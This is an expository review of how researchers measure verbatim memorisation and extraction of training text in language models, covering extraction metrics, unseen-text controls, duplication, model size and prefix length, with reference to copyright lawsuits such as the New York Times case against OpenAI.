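People who hold this view think a court should judge the chatbot with its refusals and filters switched on, because they are part of what the public uses. If they are right, ordinary conversations should contain almost no long copies of training text, even if testers with unusual access can still obtain some. Their view is compatible with refusal training leaving every memorised passage in the weights, but evidence that many ordinary users were receiving long copies would count against it.

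OpenAI describes memorisation as a rare failure of learning, which implies that copies were already scarce before the company added its output filter. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced the filter. If copies turned out to be much more common in those logs than in later output, the filter would explain much of their current rarity. This would weaken OpenAI's account of how its models learn, but not Sag's argument, because he counts a working filter in a company's favour.

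Sag's version gives companies a reason to maintain their safeguards. He notes that the courts in *Bartz* and in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case about training on books, treated measures against infringing outputs as relevant to fair use. A company that switched off its filter would therefore weaken its defence, even if the model itself stayed the same. Sag regards filters as a practical necessity, although he accepts that they will also block lawful text. His reasoning offers less protection to developers who release their models' weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

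## When a matching output proves memorisation

A matching output shows that a model memorised a text only if the words did not come from the prompt and were not so predictable that a good model would have written them without training on the text. The *New York Times*'s taxi example is an easy case, because the output followed the article for about 200 words that the prompt did not contain. Most measurements use much shorter passages, and researchers disagree about which of these show memorisation.

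### Discoverable extraction

The standard test is discoverable extraction, and developers often report its results when they release a model. A researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens from a known training text, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix) and lets it generate 50 more by greedy decoding. If these exactly match the passage's last 50 tokens (the suffix), the passage counts as extracted. The lengths vary between studies, but the usual minimum for the suffix is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because at about that length coincidence stops being a reasonable explanation for a match.

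The test works poorly on chatbots, which tend to respond to the opening of a passage instead of continuing it. Ahmed and colleagues add that outsiders have little control over how a commercial chatbot picks its tokens and typically cannot see their probabilities.

Even on a base model, the test can miss memorised text because it checks only one output. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a suffix, but the true 37th token ranked second, so the output diverged and never returned to the original. The standard test therefore records the passage as not extracted. Had greedy decoding taken the true 37th token, it would have completed the passage, because every later token ranked first. With random sampling, the whole suffix had a 16.2% chance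 of appearing, so a user would need about six attempts on average to extract it.

### Probabilistic extraction

Hayes and colleagues proposed measuring the probability of the suffix instead, which they call probabilistic extraction. The researcher runs the true text through the model once and multiplies the probabilities of the correct tokens. If the result is q, the chance of at least one success in n independent outputs is again 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. To reach a chosen probability p, one therefore needs

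n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

outputs. With q = 0.01, a 50% chance takes 69 outputs and a 90% chance takes 230. For the Pythia passage, a 90% chance takes only 14. Nobody has to generate these outputs, since q comes from a single pass through the text. When Hayes and colleagues did generate 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, the results matched the formula.

The two measures can give quite different results for the same model. On 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in the training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B. With random sampling and unlimited attempts, the figure rose to 9.04%. But the greedy rate can also overstate what users get, since a user would need more than 17 attempts at each email for 1.3% of them to have an even chance of appearing. The two measures can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than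 GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher probabilistic rate at every number of attempts.

The 9.04% figure rests on a very permissive criterion. Hayes and colleagues drew each token from the model's 40 most probable choices, so a passage can eventually appear if each of its true tokens is among those 40, however low the probability of the whole passage. To check that they were not counting lucky guesses, they ran the same measurement on 10,000 emails from a spam-detection dataset that the model had not trained on. When they required a 90% chance of a passage appearing within 500,000 attempts, 4.4% of the training emails qualified, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. The gap is large, but the comparison is loose because the two collections contain different sorts of email.

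### Near-verbatim recall

Neither method suits a chatbot that has produced several chapters of a book with small errors. A single changed word would make an exact comparison fail, and a provider's interface doesn't normally supply the token probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues therefore devised near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, which is the share of a book that appears in an output in long, ordered, almost exact passages. It works as follows:

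1. Software finds blocks of consecutive words that are identical in the book and the output, and that come in the same order in both.
2. It merges neighbouring blocks if the gap between them is at most two words in each text and the two gaps are nearly equal in length. It then drops any block shorter than 20 words.
3. It merges the remaining blocks again, this time allowing gaps of up to ten words, and drops any block shorter than 100 words.
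4. It adds up the matching words in the blocks that are left, without counting the gaps, and divides the total by the length of the book.

Suppose a 1,000-word text and an output share a 60-word block and a 55-word block, separated by two words, and an isolated 35-word block. The first merge joins the two longer blocks, which count as 115 words because the two words in the gap do not match. The 35-word block passes the 20-word filter but not the 100-word filter. Recall is therefore 115/1,000, or 11.5%. If the gap had been 15 words long, the blocks would not have merged, neither would have reached 100 words, and recall would have been zero.

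The method is deliberately strict. It excludes the 35-word block, which is almost as long as the passages in the standard test and may well be memorised. It also misses passages that appear in the wrong order and counts a repeated passage only once. Ahmed and colleagues accept these losses because they do not know what the companies trained on, so the match itself has to show that the book was in the training data. A low percentage can still be a lot of text if the book is long. For example, 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words.

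Requiring long matches also keeps imitation out of the score. In one run, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the characters and events of the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, including a pale figure stepping out of the trees. Anyone who knew the novel would recognise it, but no passage matched for long enough to count, so recall was zero. The scene is not extraction, though it may be relevant to a copyright claim.

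### Phrases that a model could guess

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often a match is only a good guess rather than memorisation. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a base model whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the data ended. For each passage, they gave the model a 50-token prefix and checked whether greedy decoding produced the true continuation.

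| Length of suffix | Training passages completed | False-positive floor from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With ten-token suffixes, the match rate for unseen text was about a quarter of the 7.54% rate for training text. A researcher who tested only training passages would have attributed all of the 7.54% to memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the matches for unseen text all came from a single passage, which on inspection contained text that was probably in the training data. The ten-token test produces ten times as many matches, but each match is much weaker evidence of memorisation.

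The same study turns this comparison into a rule for deciding when a probability is high enough. The researcher computes the probability of the true continuation for N unseen passages of the same kind, and then for the passage in question, s. The quantity

(1 + number of unseen passages scoring at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

is small if hardly any unseen passage does as well. With 5,000 unseen passages and a false-positive limit of 0.1%, the passage has to beat the fifth-highest unseen score. For ten-token suffixes on Wikipedia, that score was 0.95, so the model had to be almost certain of the continuation. For 50-token suffixes it was about nine in a million. A probability of 1% would therefore be good evidence of memorisation for a 50-token passage and no evidence at all for a ten-token one.

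The false-positive limit applies to each passage separately. Someone who tests 10,000 articles at a limit of 0.1% should expect about ten false positives even if the model has memorised none of them, so a plaintiff's few successes are weak evidence unless we know how many articles were tested.

A dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study of copyrighted books, shows how much the minimum match length matters. The study fine-tuned three models (trained them further on a small set of new texts) and reported that a model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book outside that set. It generated 100 outputs for every excerpt of a few hundred words and counted each run of five or more words that appeared anywhere in the book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that five words are far too few and that pooling thousands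 of weak matches doesn't make them strong evidence. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the study reported coverage of 20–51% although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words.

Cooper has an interest here, since he helped to develop nv-recall and other measures that require longer matches. He also accepts part of the study. Its longest single match was around 460 words, which neither guesswork nor the prompt can plausibly explain. He objects to the claim that the models reproduced most of a book, and he seems to be right. The coverage figure mixes real extraction with phrases that any fluent writer might use, and the study doesn't report the match lengths that would help to separate the two.

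### Words that the prompt supplied

Asking a chatbot to repeat a text shows nothing about its weights, as Cooper and Grimmelmann's made-up *Star Trek* parody demonstrated. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues repeated the demonstration on a larger scale with the chat version of OLMo 2 32B. It exactly copied 70.1% of 3,000 training passages and 70.6% of 3,000 passages it had not trained on. Testing with unseen text reveals the problem even if the researcher doesn't know why the outputs match.

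Prompts can also reveal the text indirectly. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* prompted its models with a detailed summary of each excerpt, about half as long as the excerpt and in the same order. It discarded any run of five words that the output shared with the summary. Cooper replies that a model can still rebuild a sentence from scattered words. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam, night and a marsh, a capable model might write eight consecutive words of the original without having memorised them.

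As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the models on invented stories instead of real books. They described the result as near-zero extraction, but GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper points out that the study cannot treat 19.4% as almost nothing in the control when the same score would count as a fifth of a book in the main experiment. Some of that 19.4% may still have been real memorisation, because GPT-4o had probably trained on the novel. The control changed the fine-tuning texts but didn't test how the method scores a book that the model has never trained on. Running the method on a recently published book would have tested this.

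Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, tried to solve the problem by limiting the length of the prompt. Their method searches for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text, and computes

compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the prompt.

Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text as memorised if the ratio of its length to the prompt's length is above 1. The idea is that a prompt shorter than the text cannot contain all of it, so the model must supply the rest. A request to repeat a passage fails this test because the prompt contains the whole passage. A 50-token opening that yields the next 50 tokens also fails, with a ratio of exactly 1, unless a shorter prompt works too. They suggest that the threshold could instead be the ratio that an ordinary compression program such as GZIP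 achieves on the text, and they leave the choice open.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that text a model has never trained on can also pass the test. A 14-token prompt made Llama 2 13B output the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line about missing the shots you don't take, an output-to-prompt ratio of 1.21. A 22-token prompt made it output a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, a ratio of 1.05. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so it cannot have memorised Brunson's remark.

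This is a fair counterexample to the threshold of 1, but it has weaknesses. The Brunson prompt reused several words from the remark, and a slightly higher threshold would have excluded it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also had to loosen the definition of success, because the original software often counted a prompt as successful when the model did not reproduce the text in free generation. They accepted a prompt if the correct tokens had an average probability of at least 0.9, which for 23 tokens can mean a chance of only about 9% of producing the whole remark. The example does show that a short text needs the same comparison with unseen text as any other, even when the prompt is shorter than the text.

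### Text that appears in many places

A long match that the prompt did not supply is good evidence that the model memorised the words, but it does not show where the model got them. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4 on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, yet the model gave a high probability to text in four small areas of this one. Those areas contained well-known quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention, which Phi 4 had presumably memorised from other sources. Copyright notices and publishers' addresses cause the same problem. An author who relied on such passages could show that the model had memorised them, but not that the developer had copied the book.

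Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, raised a more basic doubt about whether a matching output proves memorisation. They trained language models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and looked for 50-token sequences that a model completed exactly when given the first half. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of them. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained a new model. Across the model sizes they tried, the new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word.

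A model that completes a text its developer removed may have learned it from near-copies left in the training data, so such completions don't refute the argument from outputs to training data. Liu and colleagues searched the data for a random selection of the sequences that models could still complete after removal, and found near-copies of every one. The filter had missed these because they differed slightly from the original. A much stricter filter, which removed any passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, cut the sequences that models could still complete to about 1%. Most of these were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had creatively composed the missing text.

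*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the removal experiment with OLMo-2-1B. Many of the memorised sequences were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in numerous slightly different versions. Deleting one version leaves the others in the training data, which helps to explain these results.

Liu and colleagues also deliberately produced the effect. They fine-tuned models on distorted copies of three recent texts, including part of a *New York Times* article, and made sure no copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. The models could then reproduce the originals closely, and sometimes word for word. A developer checking this data only for exact matches would have reported that the article was absent, although the data contained the information needed to rebuild it.

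Liu and colleagues distinguish completion from extraction. A model completes a text if it produces the true continuation, but this counts as extraction only if the text was in the training data. They conclude that counting shared runs of tokens is a poor way to decide what was in the data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues agree that a near-copy should count as training text, but they reject the further claim that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. They argue that many of the supposedly unseen sequences were in the training data.

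The reply is persuasive about memorisation. If a model reproduces a distinctive paragraph because it trained on a version with one comma missing, its weights still encode the paragraph. The experiment does more to weaken a claim that a developer copied a particular file. A newspaper can use an output to show that a model memorised its article, but only the training records can show whether the developer got the text from the newspaper, a syndicated copy or a reader's blog.

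### Unseen books as a control

The most convincing control for a book is another book that the model cannot have memorised, usually because it came out after training ended. Ahmed and colleagues tested the four chatbots in their study on *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025. None of them produced even a loose match for the text that follows its opening.

With open-weight models, researchers can compare probabilities directly. In the study of books, Cooper and colleagues counted a 50-token suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or about 87% per token. They then applied the same procedure to books from 2025, including the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every suffix in the novel had a probability below one in a thousand trillion, so the 0.1% threshold was more than a trillion times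 higher.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used unseen books to set the threshold. They paired four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 with later books by the same authors, to keep style and genre similar. For example, they paired *The Da Vinci Code* with Dan Brown's *The Secret of Secrets* from 2025. They used the highest probability for any suffix in the later book as the threshold for the earlier one. They first had to remove quotations of older text from the later books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the 2025 prequel to *The Hunger Games*, quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama could certainly have memorised.

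For the 70-billion-parameter model, the resulting thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The study therefore proposes to call a text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and is also almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

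The distinction is useful because the two sides in the *Times* lawsuit are arguing about different figures. A figure like the 68.5% matters to those who say the model contains the book, while one like the 12.3%, or less, matters to those who care what people can extract from the model. Even the 12.3% depends on the user already having the true opening of every passage.

The higher figure also has a weaker guarantee than the Wikipedia test, where random samples from one population allowed the researchers to state a false-positive rate. The threshold for books is the highest score from a single control book, whose overlapping passages are not independent, and a different control book could have given a different threshold. The finding doesn't depend on the exact value, though, because 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still scored above a threshold a hundred thousand times higher. Some works have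 no good control. For Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, researchers would have to use other detective fiction because he can't write a new one.

### When nothing comes out

All these methods are designed to avoid false positives, even if they miss some memorised text, because researchers generally consider a false claim of memorisation worse than a missed case. The resulting figures are therefore usually lower bounds on what a model has memorised, and a failed test means only that one procedure did not recover the text. For weakly memorised passages, the result can also depend on what else is in the prompt, as Satvaty and colleagues found with retrieved documents.

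In the chatbot experiments, for example, all four chatbots failed at the first step on both the unseen 2025 novel and *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance. The romance is in a pirated collection of books that several developers have used for training. We can't tell from the failure whether the chatbots hadn't memorised it or had memorised parts that this procedure did not reach.

Someone with access to the weights can look for evidence against memorisation by checking whether a book's passages score any higher than those of a comparable unseen book. For Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, which was in Llama 3.1's training data, the two sets of scores overlapped almost completely, and only one passage exceeded the threshold. Another prompt might still recover something, but this is much better evidence than a chatbot's failure to continue the first page.

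## How success varies with prefix length, duplication and model size

A model may fail to return a training text because the prefix was too short, the text was rare in the training data, or the model was too small to memorise it. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), several of whom had earlier extracted text from GPT-2, measured all three effects in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They found a simple pattern in each, though later work has complicated all three.

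### Three relations in one family of models

The study used GPT-Neo, a family of four base models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection, so the researchers could take prefixes directly from the training data. They applied the standard test of discoverable extraction, with 50-token suffixes.

A random sample of the Pile would contain almost no heavily repeated text, so the study used a sample that over-represents it. For each passage length from 50 to 500 tokens, the sample includes 1,000 passages that occur six to eight times in the Pile, 1,000 that occur 724 to 861 times, and 1,000 for each frequency band in between. It contains about half a million passages in total. Extraction rates on this sample are much higher than those for typical training text, so the differences between the rates matter more than their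 level.

The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given a 50-token prefix and 65% when given a 450-token prefix. A tenfold increase in model size raised the completion rate by 19 percentage points. The models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, and the rate rose steadily with the number of occurrences.

All three relations were roughly log-linear, which means that multiplying the quantity by a given factor always adds about the same number of percentage points. For model size N, for example,

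share extracted ≈ a + 19 × log₁₀ N,

where a is a constant. The figures for prefix length can be read in the same way. Going from 50 to 450 tokens multiplies the length by nine and adds 32 points, or about ten points per doubling. On a straight line between those two figures, the model would complete about 43% of passages with 100 tokens, 53% with 200 and 63% with 400. The 50 tokens that take an opening from 50 to 100 therefore help as much as the 200 that take it from 200 to 400. The line can't continue indefinitely, since it would reach 100% at about 5,000 tokens.

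The researchers used different passages at each prefix length, which weakens the comparison. A 500-token passage that recurs a hundred times is probably a licence or a whole copied page, while a 100-token one may be a fragment of a template. Some of the 32 points could therefore reflect the kind of text rather than the length of the prefix.

The relation with model size is better controlled. Larger models are better at predicting text in general, so they might complete more passages without having memorised more. To test this, Carlini and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger versions of GPT-2 did hardly any better than smaller ones. The passages it completed were mostly number sequences, common phrases and repetitions of the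 same few tokens.

On a random sample of the Pile, the effects were in the same direction but much smaller. With openings of 950 tokens, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 7% of passages and the 125-million-parameter model completed 4%. A 48-fold increase in size added only three percentage points, whereas the formula for the repeated passages implies about 32. GPT-2 completed 2%. The researchers concluded that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

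Results for other model families were mixed. Google's T5 models, which learn by filling gaps in text, also memorised more as they grew, but far less overall than GPT-Neo. A 3-billion-parameter T5 model perfectly filled the gaps in 3.5% of passages that occurred 100 times in its training data, while GPT-Neo 2.7B completed 53.6% of passages that were equally common in the Pile. T5's success rate also did not always rise with the number of copies. It was higher for passages with 138 to 158 copies than for those with 159 to 196, apparently because many passages in the less frequent group were mostly blank space.

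Meta's OPT models were a bigger exception. The largest one tested, with 66 billion parameters, memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, despite having about 500 times as many parameters. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and used only part of the Pile, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful curation or a slight change in the data explained the difference. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to memorisation when comparing models from different families, though it is a reasonable one within a family.

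### How much duplication matters

Repeated text is common even in cleaned collections. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages whose creators had removed repeated paragraphs. One 61-word sentence of wedding-decoration advice still occurred more than 60,000 times.

The team trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original C4 dataset and two more on versions with much of the repeated text removed. Each model generated 100,000 samples without a prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.9% of the first model's tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data, compared with 0.19% and 0.14% for the other two. Prompts made the effect of duplication easier to see. When the first model was given 32 tokens from a passage with near-copies elsewhere in the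 data, it reproduced the continuation exactly or with small differences more than 40% of the time.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often models generated particular training sequences without a prompt. A sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy. If generation were proportional to the number of copies, it would have appeared only ten times as often. Over this range, the rate grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies.

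This differs from the log-linear relation, in which each doubling of the copies adds only a fixed number of points, because the two studies measured different things. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a model generates a text without being given its opening. A text with one copy is so unlikely to appear this way that a thousandfold increase can still leave it rare. The GPT-Neo study measured the share of passages that a model completes when given the true opening, and that share cannot exceed 100%.

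Neither study controlled which texts were repeated. Licences, product templates and automatically generated pages recur more often than novels and are easier to predict, so some of the apparent effect of duplication could come from the kind of text. To rule this out, a researcher has to insert texts into the training data at random and then train a model on that data.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned book passages, biographies and other texts to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. More copies produced more memorisation, and the larger model needed fewer of them. In an 8-billion-parameter model, recent Wikipedia passages with four copies already had noticeably higher probabilities, but exact extraction only began to show a difference at 16 copies.

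Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the inserted texts less than models trained on 100 billion, although each text appeared equally often in both training sets. In the 1-billion-parameter models, texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training were forgotten by the end, while texts that appeared only in the last quarter were memorised better than texts spread throughout. Knowing that a developer used twenty copies of an article is therefore not enough to tell whether the model memorised it.

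In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) used much longer texts. They trained three models on 83 billion tokens that included 500 excerpts from public-domain books at each of several frequencies. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of an excerpt and recorded the longest continuation it reproduced without error. The number of excerpts that reached that length is in brackets.

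| Copies in training | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

At 128 copies, the largest model reproduced about half of the excerpts perfectly for 8,000 tokens (about 6,000 words), while the 3-billion-parameter model did so for three. With fewer than eight copies, no model reproduced a continuation of this kind. Eight copies is not a general minimum, because the amount of other training text also matters a great deal, but the results show how quickly memorisation can go from nothing to thousands of words as the number of copies increases.

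These relations also depend on the training method, which can apparently prevent memorisation even in a large model trained on many copies of a text. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open base models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, whose developers used a "goldfish loss" that leaves selected tokens out of the training objective. They too inserted book excerpts into the training data up to 128 times. Neither model showed any memorisation of the excerpts, even when prompted with openings of 5,000 tokens.

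### Where an opening starts

Xu and colleagues found that longer prefixes did not always improve recall. When the prefix came from the beginning of an excerpt, the smaller models recalled more from short prefixes than from long ones, while the 8-billion-parameter model did well with both. When the prefix started a few dozen tokens into the excerpt, recall fell sharply in every model. Longer prefixes then helped a great deal but never made up the whole loss. The researchers suggest that models rely heavily on the earliest tokens in their input to retrieve a memorised text.

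*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar gap in models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Prompting with 100-token prefixes from the start of a repeated excerpt recovered much more text than prompting with prefixes of the same length from positions spread across it.

The design of the book experiment may exaggerate the effect. Each excerpt filled a whole training sequence, so its first words always appeared in the same position. Developers commonly join documents before cutting them into training sequences, so documents begin at many different positions. Even so, a failed test on a passage from the middle of a text is weaker evidence against memorisation than it looks.

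Models can reproduce some training text without being given its opening. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared the output of three open base models with their complete training data. In three of the four combinations of model and training collection tested, output generated from no prompt or a single common word contained about as much training text as continuations of 50-token openings, or more. Most of this text was duplicated licences, code and templates. The length of the opening matters most for extracting a particular text, especially one with few copies in the training data.

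### Longer openings and retrieved documents

The main evidence on prefix length in instruction-following models comes from Satvaty and colleagues' experiment with retrieved documents. The experiment measured how many of about 49,400 web passages were extractable without a document.

| Model | 32-token opening | 64-token opening | 128-token opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 116 | 384 | 659 |
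| OLMo 2 7B | 87 | 325 | 582 |
| Falcon 7B | 44 | 285 | 571 |

Making the opening four times longer multiplied the number of extractable passages by about six for Llama and thirteen for Falcon. It also made both models' results less dependent on the related document. For Falcon, the share of extractable passages that could be extracted both alone and after a related document rose from 73% to 95%.

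Satvaty and colleagues conclude that documents suppress more passages than they make extractable. Their counts support this for the shortest openings, where a related document reduced the number of extractable passages by 21 for Llama and 13 for OLMo and left Falcon's unchanged. With 128-token openings, however, the number rose by 13 for Llama and 10 for OLMo and fell by 4 for Falcon. Documents seem to cause net suppression only with short openings, and their net effect with long ones is close to zero.

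A preceding document can still greatly change the chance that a model completes a particular passage. Llama had about a 6% chance of completing some boilerplate from an online business directory, but the chance fell below one in 10²¹ when a question about statistical plots preceded the opening. For a passage from Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", the chance rose from about one in 1.7 billion to one in 6,700. The document before it included a discussion of words for people who love silence, and the poem mentions silence in its second line.

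The word "extractable" needs some care here. The threshold, about one in nine million, is a log-probability of −16 for the whole 32-token continuation, or −0.5 per token. This corresponds to an average probability of about 0.61 per token, which sounds high, but

0.61³² ≈ e⁻¹⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷,

so someone would need around six million attempts for an even chance of seeing a passage that only just qualifies. Satvaty and colleagues wanted to include borderline cases, and they consider this number of attempts realistic for an automated attack. They found the same pattern with thresholds from about one in 22,000 to one in 3.6 billion. But their counts say little about what a person would see in a few tries.

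It is also uncertain whether each model was trained on the passages, which came from the part of the Pile that draws on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The study treats them as training data because all three model families used text from Common Crawl, but developers filter that archive differently and don't all keep the same pages. The study does not report searching any model's training data for the passages. This was possible for OLMo 2, whose data is public, but it is impossible for most open-weight models, as Barmina and colleagues point out. If many of the passages were absent from the data, the counts understate how often the models memorised the passages they did train on.

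The results could also overstate memorisation, since some passages may have been extractable because they were predictable. In one published example, the continuation repeats a gamer's question that the opening already contains almost in full. Another is a series of web-server error messages that differ only in their line numbers. Such matches are more likely with continuations of 32 tokens than with the usual 50. Longer openings also make ordinary text easier to predict, so without a comparison on unseen passages we cannot attribute the whole rise from 116 to 659 to memorisation.

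### Two hundred books, fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues' study of books has a firmer basis, because the Llama and Pythia models are known to have been trained on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. The researchers tested 200 of these books on 14 open-weight base models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, each time using 50 tokens as the prefix and measuring the probability of the next 50. *The Great Gatsby* required about 27,000 measurements. They reported coverage, the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one continuation whose probability reaches a threshold, usually 0.1%.

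By the same standard, Llama 3.1 70B could produce about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but coverage varied widely between books. It was effectively complete for George Orwell's *1984*, while it was below 2% for most of the 200 books and above 10% for many others. This pattern lies between two extremes that would give the same 0.6% average. In one, the model would have memorised a few sentences of every book. In the other, it would have memorised about 1,200 books of average length in full and nothing of the rest.

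The difference between books is clearest in a comparison of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data. The table gives coverage at two stricter thresholds.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
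| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The newer of the two Llama models had memorised far more of *Harry Potter*, although the two are nearly the same size, come from the same company and were both trained on Books3. Model size therefore cannot explain the gap. Newer Llama versions generally memorised more of particular books than older ones of similar size. Larger models usually memorised more than smaller ones, but there can be exceptions for books that almost no model has memorised. For *Sandman Slim*, the small Pythia model had slightly higher coverage than Llama 3.1 70B at the 50% threshold, though both figures are tiny.

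Models from different companies differed just as much. Llama 3.1 70B had 49.1% coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. It is unclear how much of this gap is due to how the models were built, because Alibaba and DeepSeek have not disclosed whether they trained on Books3.

Popular books tended to be the most memorised, probably because their text is duplicated more often in the training data. People quote *Harry Potter* widely online, for example, and pirated copies are easy to find. The random insertions by Wei and colleagues support this explanation. When popular and unpopular books had the same number of copies in the training data, the 1-billion-parameter model memorised them about equally, and the 8-billion-parameter model memorised the popular ones only slightly more. Duplication could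 also explain why some parts of a book are memorised more than others. The seven largest models in the study by Cooper and colleagues had all memorised the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations that are widely repeated online.

*Beloved* also best illustrates the effect of prefix length. Coverage for Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token openings to nearly 80% with 800-token openings. The researchers used the same book at every length, which avoids the weakness in the GPT-Neo results. The gains shrank as the openings grew, and parts of the book were never extracted. For *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the unseen novel used as a control, longer openings did not raise coverage above zero outside the copyright notice. Longer openings therefore revealed memorised text rather than making the text easier to guess.

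An 800-token opening is about 600 words, and the continuation is only about 37. Someone who needs two pages of *Beloved* to obtain its next two sentences gains very little, which supports the view that extraction matters less than it seems. But Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page *Harry Potter* book, starting from a few words of its first line. Each stretch of output served as the opening for the next, so the only other text they supplied from the book was chapter headings where the model stopped. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case, unlike most of the books they tested.

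The researchers drew half of the 200 books at random from Books3 and picked the rest by hand, including popular titles and works by authors who had sued Meta. The study can show how widely memorisation varies, but because the books are not a representative sample, the share of them that a model has memorised is not a reliable estimate for the whole collection.

### From base models to aligned models

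Of these three factors, the studies covered here measured only prefix length on aligned models, and that evidence is limited. Satvaty and colleagues used instruction-tuned models but left out the chat template, which lowers measured memorisation. Their three models were similar in size and came from different developers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

The evidence on duplication and model size comes from base models. It is reasonable to infer that the same patterns hold for what chatbots have memorised, because an aligned model starts out as a base model and retains what that model memorised. Whether a chatbot will output the text is harder to predict. A novel with thousands of copies online is the kind of text a model is most likely to memorise, but the developer may also have taken particular care to make the model refuse to reproduce it.

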